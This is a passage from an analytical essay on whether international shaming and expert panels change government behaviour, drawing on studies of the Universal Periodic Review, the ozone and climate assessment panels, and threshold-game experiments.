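Aloisi's (2024) review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming* highlights the book's example of Uganda, where the government called foreign support for gay rights neocolonialism and President Museveni signed the Anti-Homosexuality Act in public to show that he had defended the country's independence. In Nigeria, an international campaign for Amina Lawal, who faced death by stoning for adultery in 2002, spread incorrect information about her. Local activists suffered retaliation for this and asked the foreign campaigners to stop.

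Terman argues that governments criticise rivals most, even though criticism helps least there, because condemning a rival is less risky than condemning an ally. If, as her theory suggests, criticism from allies does good and criticism from rivals does harm, a study that averages the two could find no effect even if both effects are large.

Jack Snyder, another political scientist, puts more weight on emotion. People get part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so an attack on their country's customs can feel like contempt for them personally. According to Schmidt's summary of Snyder's work from 2020, they may then cling to the custom and resist the outsiders. Snyder, Stephen Hopgood and Leslie Vinjamuri have also warned that this reaction can last, because it may become part of laws and institutions. The danger should be greater when critics condemn a custom that many people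 share than when they expose a secret prison.

Albek (2025), in *The End of Shame?*, tested how 2,194 people in the Philippines reacted to criticism of the government. They read about an invented event in which police, on government orders, attacked peaceful protesters, injuring several and killing two. Some also read a condemnation from Amnesty. Compared with those who did not, their approval of the government's handling of the protest was 7 percentage points higher, and their support for the government was 4 points higher. These differences came from people who already supported the government at least moderately, while its opponents did not react.

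Other participants read the condemnation followed by a reply from the government. The most effective reply was that force had been necessary for security. Approval among people who read it was 20 points higher than among people who had read only about the event. Governments seem to know that this reply works. Albek also studied 20 real cases of shaming between 2003 and 2021, and in 18 of them the government justified the abuse as a response to some threat.

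But everyone in the experiment already knew about the killings, including the people who saw no condemnation. Where the press is censored, people may learn of abuses through criticism from abroad, a benefit the experiment didn't measure. Its result is therefore evidence against condemning abuses, but not against reporting them. Albek herself suggests describing abuses in more neutral language.

But in several experiments Albek mentions, typically in Western democracies, shaming made people more critical of abuses or of their government. Schmidt cites survey experiments by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) as evidence against backlash. Guess and Coppock gave Americans information that contradicted their views on subjects such as gun control, and found no sign that it strengthened those views. This counts against any theory that people harden their views whenever they hear something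 unwelcome. It is weaker evidence against Terman and Snyder, because no foreigner was condemning the participants' country.

### Critics with an audience at home

If criticism often fails, one explanation for why governments produce so much of it is that they do it for their own voters. *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?* (Bassan-Nygate, 2025) tested this explanation with two survey experiments in the United States in 2022.

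The 1,200 people in the first experiment read about an unnamed country that was violating human rights. Half read that the US government had publicly condemned the country at the UN, and half read that it had not. The violations continued in both versions, so nobody could credit the condemnation with success. On a scale from 1 to 7, the condemnation still raised approval of how the US government had handled the matter from 3 to 5.3, and the belief that the government respected human rights from 3.7 to 5.4.

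Opposition to torture in the United States fell slightly, from 5.8 to 5.6. Bassan-Nygate attributes this to moral licensing, a tendency to excuse something bad after one's own side has done something good. In the second experiment, with 3,000 people, some read that the offending country was an American ally. Condemnation again raised approval, by about 1.4 points, and by at least as much when the target was an ally. The effect on opposition to torture was statistically significant only after adjustment for other factors, and it seemed to come from people who read about a country that was not an ally, so the result is tentative.

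The gains in approval are probably larger than a real government could expect, because the participants had nothing else to judge the government on. Bassan-Nygate also compared survey data from more than 70 countries between 2008 and 2020. People were slightly more likely to vote for a government the year after it criticised more countries at the UPR. The link was weak, and few voters follow the UPR.

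When governments criticise each other for domestic reasons, the fact that they keep doing so is weaker evidence that criticism works, though it may still help the people it is meant to help. The finding applies less to the UN's unpaid experts, who have no voters to please.

### Governments that hold back

Hafner-Burton raises another problem with her own results, and credits the point to the political scientist James Fearon. A country may use more terror after criticism than before, but still less than it would have used without the criticism. Schmidt likewise argues that governments can change their behaviour before monitors arrive as well as afterwards.

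A simple model shows how much this could hide. A government goes ahead with an abuse if

$$G > pC$$

where $G$ is what it expects to gain, $p$ is the chance of exposure and $C$ is what exposure would cost it. Suppose that 100 governments have gains spread evenly from 1 to 100, that the chance of exposure is one half and that exposure costs 60. Then $pC$ is 30, so 30 governments hold back and 70 go ahead. Critics expose 35 of the 70. Those governments had already allowed for the cost, so they carry on. A researcher who looks at what happened after the criticism finds no improvement in any of the 35, and concludes that criticism is useless, although the threat of it stopped 30 governments from starting.

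This is the logic behind the OpenGlobalRights study of monitoring, and it is a good reply to studies that look only at what follows criticism. But it offers little to people whose government is already abusing them. It also depends on $C$ being positive. Where defiance wins votes, as Terman describes, $C$ can be negative, and a greater chance of exposure then makes abuse more attractive.

Exposure harms many governments even when the critic has no power to punish them. Peterson, Murdie and Asal (2016), in *Human Rights NGO Shaming and the Exports of Abusive States*, found that abuse alone did not damage a country's exports, but that it did more damage the more attention human rights organisations drew to it. The effect depended on how far the importing countries respected human rights themselves. Criticism without consequences may therefore be less common than the sceptics' argument assumes.

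### What the sceptics expect to find

If the sceptics are right, we should expect governments to answer letters, accept recommendations and pass laws they can easily leave unenforced, but to change their conduct much less. Where abuse keeps a ruler in power, conduct should hardly change at all unless an ally or trading partner penalises the abuse. Critics whom the public sees as hostile should get the worst results.

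Some of the optimists' best evidence also fits these predictions. Kelley and Simmons's trafficking study, for instance, measured whether governments passed new laws but not how they applied them.

The sceptics' view risks becoming impossible to refute, because they can dismiss any reform as one that was easy for the government to make. Schmidt found extra prisoner releases, for example, but a sceptic can answer that the police are free to arrest other people soon afterwards. To make their view testable, sceptics have to say in advance which changes they consider hard. Reductions in torture and political killing are the obvious candidates, though a government that cannot control its police would fail to achieve them even if it wanted to.

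## The case that scientific panels work by informing, not by shaming

Optimists and sceptics about shaming both assume that a government knows what it wants, and they disagree about whether criticism can make it accept something else. A third group of scholars starts from problems where governments do not yet know what they want. In 1970, ministers had no reason to care which gas propelled hairspray from a can. It was often a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC). Chemists then worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer, and in 1987 governments agreed to halve CFC production.

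On this view, scientific assessment panels work, when they do, by showing governments that something they value is at risk, so they don't need a violator to name.

### Experts who help governments decide what they want

The best-known version of the theory comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, which opened a journal issue on expertise and international policy. He described epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject that matters for policy. Their members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests for what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy aim. An example would be a network of atmospheric chemists who think CFCs destroy ozone, agree on which measurements would prove it, and want governments to respond. Chemists as a profession would not qualify, because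 they share no policy aim.

Experts gain influence when governments are uncertain. A minister faces a problem whose consequences nobody in her department can work out, and the right policy depends partly on what other countries do. She turns to specialists, who explain how the process works and what each policy would probably lead to. She uses their advice to work out her country's interests, and her government then argues the same case abroad. Some of the specialists take posts in ministries and international secretariats. Their view becomes part of the routine there, and the cooperation it supports can outlast the power of the countries that first pushed for it.

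Haas expected a state's willingness to follow experts to depend heavily on how power is distributed among states. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the issue, studied the British and American economists who helped design the economic order after the Second World War. He found that experts could agree only on matters away from the main political fights.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than for either of its rivals. The contributors compared policymakers' beliefs over time, and compared countries with and without active experts. But a government may listen to experts because it already agrees with them, which is the selection problem again. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research looked only at groups of scientists and at single cases. A case study can show that a minister repeated the scientists' argument, but it can't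 easily show what she would have done without them.

Researchers can now at least measure whether a network exists. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025) maps who writes papers with whom among the scientists whom international organisations cite most. Climate modellers form one dense network with a dominant core, while researchers in data science and AI form several smaller, separate ones. (Writing papers together does not prove that people share a policy aim, so this is only a rough test.)

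### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Many expert reports change nothing. In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues concluded that whether an assessment has influence depends on three judgements its audience makes about it.

- Salience is whether it helps with a decision the audience actually faces.
- Credibility is whether the science looks sound.
- Legitimacy is whether the process looks fair, unbiased and properly authorised.

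Audiences can disagree about whether a report is legitimate. Officials in Brussels might accept a deforestation study by European scientists, while officials in Brasília ask why nobody consulted Brazilians.

An assessment has to reach a threshold on each of three qualities: salience, credibility and legitimacy. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues found that these qualities sometimes support each other and sometimes conflict. Their cases included water management in the United States, El Niño forecasts in southern Africa and fisheries in the North Atlantic.

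Suppose a panel studies a shared fish stock, and ministers want to know how many tonnes their fleets may catch next year. If the panel names a figure, its report becomes more salient, but the scientists are drawn into a dispute about jobs, and fishing companies start to question their data. If the panel adds members from every fishing nation, it gains legitimacy, but drafting takes longer and the report may arrive after the ministers have set the limit. Letting governments edit the text could win their support, but the panel could lose its credibility. Some changes help with both credibility and legitimacy. For example, fishermen who supply their own catch records improve the data and are more likely to regard the result as fair.

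### Ozone: a treaty that was waiting for advice

Ozone is the favourite example of this view's supporters. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999), a history by the assessment panels themselves, begins in the early 1970s, when researchers worried that a fleet of supersonic aircraft might thin the ozone layer. In the mid-1970s, chemists proposed that sunlight breaks CFCs apart high in the atmosphere, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone.

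After ten more years of research, the case was still incomplete. In 1985 scientists could not clearly separate any ozone loss due to CFCs from natural variation, but they predicted substantial losses in later decades if emissions kept growing. That year scientists also reported strange behaviour in the ozone over Antarctica that nobody could yet explain. Many uses of CFCs had no substitute, and testing new chemicals for safety would be expensive. But more than half of the CFCs produced went into less valuable products such as aerosol sprays, noisemakers and toys, for which alternatives already existed.

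Governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985 that committed them to addressing ozone depletion and set out a process for doing so. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 added numerical limits, starting with a freeze on the main CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers), followed by a 50% cut in the CFCs.

Under Article 6, the protocol also requires governments to reassess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment. In 1989 they set up panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics. By early 1999 the panels had produced 60 reports.

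The technology panel is the most unusual of them because engineers from industry sit on its committees alongside academics and officials. Some of the people who assess whether a new refrigerant works also build refrigerators. UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* sets out rules that address all three of the audience's judgements. Governments decide which questions the panel answers, which keeps it salient. They also nominate its members, but members take no instructions from governments or companies, and the reports must reflect minority views. About half the seats should go to developing countries. The panel does not recommend policy or judge any country's plans.

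Governments then used the advice to agree in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 to move the date for richer countries forward to 1996. They did this partly through "adjustments", which tighten the limits on a chemical already on the treaty's list. Adjustments bind every member without a new round of ratification, so a technical finding could become a legal duty within months.

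In 2016 governments also agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The panels' 2022 assessment estimated that these cuts will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). In 2026 the technology panel was estimating how much money a fund for developing countries needs for 2027 to 2029, according to a UNEP meeting note.

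The physical results are good. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was among the five weakest since 1992. At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. But Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that emissions from chemical manufacturing, together with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

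It is harder to say how much of this the panels caused. Governments signed the 1987 treaty before the panels existed, so credit for the start belongs to earlier research. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and the fund helped poorer members pay for the change. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg treat the trade restrictions as the treaty's means of enforcement in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). A sceptic like Downs could reasonably count ozone as a success for penalties. But trade restrictions can only enforce a limit, while the panels assessed which chemicals to restrict and how soon industry could do without them.

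### Climate: better known, and less clearly effective

Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and 195 countries now belong to it. Its latest full assessment had 782 authors, drew on 66,000 articles and received almost 200,000 review comments, according to Kenny and Geese (2025) in *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*.

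The IPCC has governments approve each report's summary line by line so that they feel they own the findings. A minister whose own officials agreed to a sentence cannot easily call it foreign propaganda. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes borrowing parts of the IPCC model, notes that the panel sets boundaries to protect its scientists' independence and describes its work as relevant to policy without prescribing it. It also notes that reports often favour outcomes with numerical estimates, because authors can agree on those.

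Requiring governments to approve a report can weaken it. In *The future of Global Environmental Assessments* (2026), Bennett, Reid and colleagues review the development of a field that has produced more than 140 assessments since 1977, and they warn that government involvement can lead to vague, unthreatening conclusions. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied governments' comments on the latest summary about cutting emissions and argue that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias the text. Politics also affects what the panel studies and when. In *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*, Merner (2025) describes how political dynamics shaped the outcome of a meeting where governments decide on budgets and report outlines.

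The IPCC's influence on the agenda is fairly clear. Bennett and colleagues credit its reports with making climate a subject for serious research money and international coordination, and with giving negotiators a shared scientific basis for the UN climate treaty. Their review is partly an insiders' account, since one of them, Walter Reid, directed an earlier global assessment of ecosystems. *The selective use of physics knowledge in policy* (2026) counts how often policy documents cite one another. In the category that includes climate science, IPCC reports account for most of the citations. Reports from think tanks such as the Heartland Institute, which is known for disputing mainstream climate science, come some way behind. Since these reports are cited too, the counts are a better measure of attention than of agreement.

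Press coverage of a panel's findings may not reach the people who vote on laws. Kenny and Geese asked 100 British MPs by what year global emissions had to peak to keep warming to 1.5°C. The IPCC's answer, 2025, had been in headlines across the British press the year before. Just under 15% chose it from six possible dates, compared with the roughly 17% expected from random guessing. Nearly a third chose 2040 or later. Among Labour MPs, 27% were right, compared with under 9% of Conservatives. Kenny and Geese caution that they tested only one finding, and an MP can support cutting emissions without knowing the date. Still, Britain has passed pioneering climate laws, so awareness is unlikely to be much better in most other parliaments.

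Whether the IPCC has lowered emissions is disputed. Emissions kept rising through decades of reports and negotiations, but they might have risen faster without the science, and nobody can observe what would have happened. A more practical difficulty, according to a memo from the United Nations University (UNU), is that environmental treaties often have no defined process for taking up a panel's findings. Bennett and colleagues add that assessments are aimed mainly at environment ministries and treaty bodies, and that those ministries may have limited power to change policy.

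### What differed

The two cases differed much more in the problem and the treaty than in the quality of the science, so scientific quality does not explain their very different outcomes. Both panels had large, respected groups of experts, and some of the people were the same. Robert Watson, who co-edited the 1999 ozone history, was chairing the IPCC when the book came out.

| | Ozone | Climate |
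|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Already available for over half of CFC use, and soon found for most of the rest | Slow to become cheap, and still lacking for some uses |
| Cost of acting | Small compared with any national economy | Falls on energy, transport, industry and farming |
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Almost everyone who burns fuel |
| Treaty | Shared limits, with a scheduled review that uses the panels' advice | Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own pledge |
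| Penalty for staying out | Trade restrictions | None |

Two cases are too few to show how much each factor in the table contributed. The factors also affect one another, since governments accept strict limits and penalties more easily when complying is cheap.

### What happens when nobody knows where the danger lies

Experiments can vary one factor at a time. In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg reported an experiment in which 500 students in Germany played a game in groups of ten. Each player could put up to twenty chips into a common pot. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Each member of the group received 5 cents for every chip in the pot, whoever had contributed it. If the pot fell short of a threshold, which represented a climate tipping point, every player lost €15. The 10-cent chips alone were not enough to reach the threshold.

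Some groups knew the threshold was exactly 150 chips. Others knew only a range centred on 150, and a computer drew the actual threshold after they had contributed. Before contributing, players announced how much they intended to give, but these pledges were not binding.

Theory predicts a sharp break. Suppose that everyone else does their share and one player considers keeping back a €1 chip. She saves €1 and gives up 5 cents of return, so she gains 95 cents. If the range is 10 chips wide, the missing chip adds a one-in-ten chance of losing €15. That costs her €1.50 on average, so she pays. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is only 75 cents, and she keeps the chip. The break-even width is

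$$\phi=\frac{X}{c_B-b}=\frac{15}{1-0.05}\approx 15.8 \text{ chips}$$

where $X$ is the loss, $c_B$ the price of an expensive chip and $b$ the return on it. The students behaved much as the theory predicts:

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups (out of 10) that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
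| 140–160 | 20 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 (one group slightly reduced its risk) | 18% |

Better information changed the outcome only when it changed what a selfish player would do. A panel that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would have done excellent science, but every group would still have failed. Most of the improvement came from narrowing the range from 20 to 10.

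### Promises under review

Two years later, the same researchers tested whether review by other players could help where uncertainty is wide. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) modelled the Paris Agreement, under which countries make pledges and then examine one another's progress. The 195 students played in groups of five, with 100 chips per group, most of them expensive. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each player was certain to lose €20, and the risk fell steadily to zero at 100 chips. Each group chose a target, each player announced a pledge, and everyone then contributed in two rounds.

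Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) after the pledges, between the two rounds of giving, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

When review came after the pledges or at the end, players proposed targets about 13 chips higher than the average of 79 in groups without review. Pledges also rose, but by less, and no version of review clearly raised contributions. The best result came from review at the end, where groups gave 19% more and the average risk of disaster fell from 84% to 62%, but a difference that size could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

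If that increase is real, people must have been anticipating the grades, because the grades appeared only after the last round of giving. Governments that hold back for fear of exposure would also be acting in anticipation.

Higher targets affected behaviour, but weakly. Each extra chip in the group's target was associated with about a fifth of a chip more pledged by each player, and each extra chip pledged was associated with about a third of a chip more actually given. Players' expectations of the others mattered more. One or two people giving almost nothing in the first round was usually enough to make a group fail, partly because others then gave less in the second.

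Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm, and they recommend combining it with other measures. The students in their experiment faced no voters or newspapers, so the results may understate how much review can influence a government. The results may also overstate its influence, because each of the five players could see exactly what the others had given. Real countries are far more numerous and state their pledges in different units.

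### If uncertainty is the main finding

These results are a problem for a panel whose main finding is that nobody knows where the danger lies, which may often be the case with AI. If the range of possible thresholds is wide, an honest report gives each government a reason to leave prevention to others.

Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, argue that uncertainty is a reason to do more, because wider uncertainty about warming raises the expected damage whenever damage grows faster than warming. Suppose that damage equals the square of the temperature rise. If the rise is certain to be 3°C, the damage is 9 units. An even chance of 2°C or 4°C means 4 or 16 units, which averages 10, and an even chance of 1°C or 5°C averages 13.

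Both arguments can be right because they concern different questions. Lewandowsky and colleagues show what would be wise for the world as a whole. In the 2014 game, too, the ten players as a group would have done best to contribute enough to be safe, however wide the range was. But even if a panel convinced every government of this, each could still be better off if another government acted instead.

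The games probably make the panel's task look simpler than it is. The students knew the range and that every figure in it was equally likely. Dannenberg and colleagues observe in *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) that earlier threshold experiments treated uncertainty as a known probability. A real panel often cannot supply such a probability.

A panel that cannot locate the danger may still be able to find a cheaper way of avoiding it, or show that one already exists. The ozone technology panel spent much of its time on this. A cheaper option can help because the break-even width depends on the price of acting as well as on the size of the loss. If the expensive chips had cost 60 cents each, the break-even width would have been about 27 chips, and the groups facing a range of 140 to 160 would have had a selfish reason to cooperate.

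Information can also help a government acting alone. Barrett and Dannenberg note that early warnings of a tipping point help countries adapt even if the warnings come too late to prevent it. A government that learns its coast is likely to flood can build a sea wall without waiting for its neighbours to agree.

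## What the Universal Periodic Review changes

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, students who graded one another's contributions at the end gave slightly more than those who did not, though the difference may be due to chance. The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) applies a similar arrangement to governments, which have carried out many of the reforms their peers recommended, but it is disputed how many of those reforms would have happened anyway.

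### Counting recommendations

The largest count is in UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014). About two and a half years after each country's first review, UPR Info asked governments, campaign groups, national human rights institutions and UN agencies what had become of the recommendations. It received comments on 11,527 recommendations across 165 countries. Governments had fully carried out 18% of these and partly carried out another 30%, so some action had followed 48% of them, with nearly half the time before the next review remaining. The figure was 55% for recommendations the government had accepted and still 19% for those it had only noted.

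UPR Info says these recommendations "triggered" action, but its success stories show that the word may overstate the review's effect. Sierra Leone ratified two conventions on child labour the month after its review in May 2011. Few governments ratify two treaties within a month of starting work on them, so the work had probably begun before the review. China refused in 2009 to reduce the number of crimes that carry the death penalty, then in 2011 removed 13 economic crimes from the list, cutting it from 68 to 55. The dates don't show whether the review influenced that decision.

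The recommendations also vary greatly in how demanding they are. Edward McMahon, a professor at the University of Vermont, sorted them into five categories by their verbs.

| What the recommendation asks | Share of those assessed | Fully carried out | Some action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek outside help or share good practice | 1% | 33% | 53% |
| Continue something | 14% | 30% | 64% |
| Consider something | 8% | 26% | 47% |
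| Take general action, such as "further steps" on education | 43% | 16% | 52% |
| Take specific action, such as commuting all death sentences | 34% | 13% | 35% |

A government asked to continue a policy can be counted as fully implementing the recommendation without doing anything new. General requests are so broad that almost any measure counts as partial implementation. Only a third of the recommendations asked for something specific, and governments had done nothing about 62% of those. Implementation also varied by subject. Governments had taken some action on 78% of the recommendations on HIV and AIDS, but none on 77% of those about the death penalty or 90% of those about freedom of movement.

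McMahon and Johnson (2016), in *Evolution Not Revolution*, argue that the process is mild because member states create their own peer reviews by consensus and so prefer encouragement to punishment. McMahon and Johnson still think the UPR does some good by gradually making it normal for one government to examine another's record, but they warn that such reviews can give an appearance of action while achieving little.

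The 48% is also less certain than the sample size suggests. UPR Info asked about 20,452 recommendations and got no scorable answer for roughly 9,400 of them. If governments had acted on none of those, the true rate would be 27%, and if they had acted on all of them, it would be 73%. The mix of respondents also varied by country. All four kinds of respondent commented on Kenya, only campaign groups commented on the United States, and nobody commented on Saudi Arabia. UPR Info warns that governments tend to describe what they have done, while campaign groups describe what is missing.

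Even with complete answers, the 48% would have no baseline. Governments pass laws and sign treaties anyway, and some of these will match one of the hundred or more recommendations a country receives. Comparing accepted recommendations with noted ones doesn't show the review's effect, because governments accept the ones they are willing to carry out. The natural comparison would be with countries that nobody reviews, but the UPR covers every UN member.

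### What the participants think

Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, instead asked the people involved, because she thought it close to impossible to separate the UPR's influence from that of everyone else pressing for the same reforms. She also argued that a review without legal force can work only if the participants believe in it, which makes their opinions worth having. She held forty interviews and ran an online survey of diplomats and the independent experts who sit on the treaty bodies.

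Most respondents on the UPR thought it put governments under pressure from other states "to a large extent" or "completely", and a slightly smaller majority said the same about pressure from the public. Only a little over a third thought the treaty bodies created that much public pressure. One interviewee explained that a UPR recommendation is hard to reject because it is followed by the name of the country that made it, which might be Germany or the United States. Another said that a government with little interest in human rights treats a treaty body's session as an academic exercise and forgets it on leaving the room. Several said that officials like to have something to report at their next review.

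A substantial majority of respondents thought that the treaty bodies gave a largely or completely accurate picture of a country, but only half thought that the UPR did, partly because politics influences what states say about each other. One interviewee suggested removing the country names from the UPR reports on Finland and China and asking readers which country respects human rights more. The interviewee expected readers to get it wrong with the UPR reports but right with the treaty bodies' reports. Interviewees found the UPR's recommendations vague but realistic, and the treaty bodies' detailed but too ambitious. No interviewee named learning as one of the UPR's successes.

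Carraro concludes that a treaty body is more useful to a government that already wants to improve, and the UPR to one that needs pressure. This is plausible, but some of the evidence that the pressure works is weak. One interviewee's example of "huge progress" was North Korea, which accepted no recommendations in the first cycle and more than a hundred in the second, but this is a change in what North Korea promised, not necessarily in what it did.

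People who spend their working lives on a process also have some reason to think it matters. Carraro's figures suggest how large this bias can be. About 77% of treaty body members thought their committees' recommendations were largely or completely feasible in practice, compared with 53% of the diplomats whose countries receive them. There is no similar comparison for the UPR, because the same diplomats take turns reviewing other countries and defending their own.

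### A lottery for review dates

Every country faces review, but not in the same year, so Schmidt could compare countries under review with the rest. On 21 September 2007 the Human Rights Council drew lots for the order of the first cycle, which had twelve sessions of 16 countries each. Every session took a set number of countries from each region, and the Council kept the same order for subsequent cycles. For most countries, then, whether the review came in 2009 or 2011 did not depend on how the government was behaving. Schmidt checked that countries under review resembled the rest in wealth, democracy, political stability and other respects. The largest difference, in population, was less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

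His working paper, dated August 2025, follows all UN members from 2008 to 2020 and compares the years in which they faced review with the years in which they did not. The model is

$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\gamma_t+\tau D_{it}+\sum_j \eta_j X_{jit}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

where $Y_{it}$ is the outcome in country $i$ in year $t$, and $D_{it}$ is 1 if the country faced review that year and 0 if it did not. The term $\alpha_i$ removes everything about a country that stays the same, and $\gamma_t$ removes whatever affected all countries in a given year. The $X$ terms are controls such as population and income, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. The quantity of interest is $\tau$, the effect of being under review.

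Schmidt measured outcomes using a database of how governments deal with past abuses. From 2008 onward, it lists 137 amnesties, 34 truth commissions (official inquiries into past abuses) and 2,589 prosecutions of state officials for human rights violations.

| In a given year, the government | No review | Review | Difference for every 45 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants an amnesty to opposition figures | 2.43% | 4.44% | About 1 more |
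| Begins prosecuting its own officials, having prosecuted none the year before | 13.5% | 18.2% | About 2 more |
| Creates a truth commission | 1.55% | 0.21% | About 0.6 fewer |

The last column shows what the percentages amount to worldwide, given that the Council held about 45 reviews a year in the first two cycles. Opposition amnesties nearly double in review years, but that is only about one extra amnesty a year. Review also leads about two more countries a year to start putting their own officials on trial, and results in one fewer truth commission roughly every twenty months. The figures don't show how many people benefit, because an amnesty for three prisoners counts the same as an amnesty for three thousand.

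Governments under review were also less likely to grant amnesties to their own officials for human rights violations, although such amnesties are very rare in any year.

Torture, political killing, overall respect for human rights, and the openness of elections and politics did not change in either direction. Schmidt tested openness because Hafner-Burton had found that political rights improved after criticism while terror sometimes grew worse. Neither happened in the UPR, where a lottery largely decided who came under scrutiny. This is the best evidence so far that routine peer review does not provoke a general backlash, though it doesn't rule out a backlash in particular countries. Schmidt cites a 2019 US State Department document about Equatorial Guinea, where the authorities arrested gay and transgender activists around the time of the country's review.

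### Reform, concealment or good timing

Schmidt explains the pattern by reactivity (the response to being watched). He borrows the idea from research on American law schools, which shifted money and learned to game the rankings once a magazine began publishing them. A government facing review wants to appear compliant, so it frees some opponents and prosecutes some officials, but it puts off a truth commission that might give its critics new evidence.

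The transcripts partly support him. In comments at the reviews over the first two cycles, words beginning with "prosecut" came up 1,373 times and words beginning with "prison" 1,218 times, while only six comments mentioned a truth commission. Governments seem to do more of what their reviewers ask about. But officials preparing for a review may simply work on the subjects that will come up and leave others, such as truth commissions, for later, and Schmidt's data cannot distinguish this neglect from hiding.

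His most vivid case is Israel's rescheduled review in October 2013. As it began, the delegation announced that Israel was releasing a group of Palestinian prisoners that night, and several of the country's harshest critics, including Syria and Libya, welcomed the news. But Israel described the releases as a way to build confidence with the Palestinians, and the United States had helped arrange an earlier one. The review may have influenced the timing of the release more than the decision to make it.

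Pakistan is a less clear-cut example. Other governments repeatedly raised impunity at its review in 2008, and in 2010 it began nine trials of officials, compared with two in 2007 and one in 2000. Although the increase looks like a response to criticism, it came two years after the review, and Schmidt finds an effect on trials only in the year of the review. When he reran the analysis as if each review had happened one, two or three years earlier or later, he found no clear effect in any of those years.

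An effect confined to a single year could mean that review produces reforms that would not otherwise have happened. It could also mean that governments move reforms they had already planned into the year when they will get credit for them. Schmidt acknowledges that his results don't settle the matter. If governments only moved their amnesties, there should be fewer in the years around a review, and he found no such dip. But a gain of two percentage points in the review year, taken from the three or four other years of the cycle, would leave a dip of only about half a point in each. With so few amnesties to count, nobody could see it. (A prisoner whose release comes two years early has gained a great deal from good timing. A prisoner whom the government keeps in jail until the review has lost by it.)

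Every country is reviewed, and the lottery decided only the timing. Schmidt can therefore compare a government's behaviour in review years with its behaviour in other years, but he can't tell how it would behave if the UPR didn't exist. If the prospect of the next review makes governments behave slightly better all the time, his method wouldn't detect it.

### Why weak courts make a difference

Schmidt used a scale from 0 to 1 for how far a country's courts constrain its leaders. He found that opposition amnesties rose, and truth commissions fell, mainly in countries near the bottom of the scale. Countries with strong courts showed no sign of either effect. The optimists' theory about voters, courts and campaigners implies the opposite pattern, with review achieving most where judges can make a government keep its commitments.

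He argues that leaders can act quickly when judges do not restrain them. Such a president can free a few opponents the week before the delegation leaves for Geneva, while a leader who answers to independent courts may have to wait for the courts. Countries with weak courts also tend to have more political prisoners to release and more past crimes to investigate. But the reforms are probably worth less there, because a ruler who can free people at will can usually arrest them again.

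The results for trials fit the theory less well. Trials increased in countries in the middle of the scale, such as Morocco and Kenya, but also in those with the strongest courts, where Schmidt had expected no response. The second increase is closer to what Simmons would predict, since independent prosecutors can use the attention a review brings. Schmidt also found that people searched Google for human rights topics more often when their own country was under review, so at least some of the public seems to notice.

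### How firm the results are

Truth commissions are so rare that a few governments' decisions could change this result. The study covers about 470 reviews. Governments created one truth commission in review years, compared with about seven if they had created them at the same rate as in other years. If three more governments had happened to set theirs up in a review year, the rate would have been 0.85% instead of 0.21%, which is still lower than in other years but much less striking.

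The lottery also did not set the timing of every review. Switzerland and Colombia volunteered to go early, and Haiti moved to the end of the first cycle after its earthquake in 2010. More importantly, 56 countries already sat on the Human Rights Council or were about to join it, and a separate rule tied their first review to the end of their term. Schmidt argues that this rule is harmless, because the Council adopted it after those countries had won their seats. But a member near the end of its term may want another term, which would give it a reason besides the review to release prisoners that year.

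To see how much this matters, he reran the lottery 10,000 times and checked how often chance alone produced effects as large as the real ones. The results for amnesties, trials and truth commissions all held up when the 56 countries' dates could vary like other countries' dates. When he kept those dates fixed, the result for opposition amnesties still held up, but the other two weakened. This second test is deliberately severe, since more than a quarter of UN members contribute nothing to it. Even so, we can be fairly confident about the amnesties and less confident about the trials and truth commissions.

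### Inside one government

Lane (2026), in *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK*, followed what happens to recommendations in the British government, Parliament and courts after a review, a stage that statistics from 193 countries can't show. Britain received 737 recommendations in its four reviews between 2008 and 2022. It has strong courts, so Schmidt's theory would predict little response.

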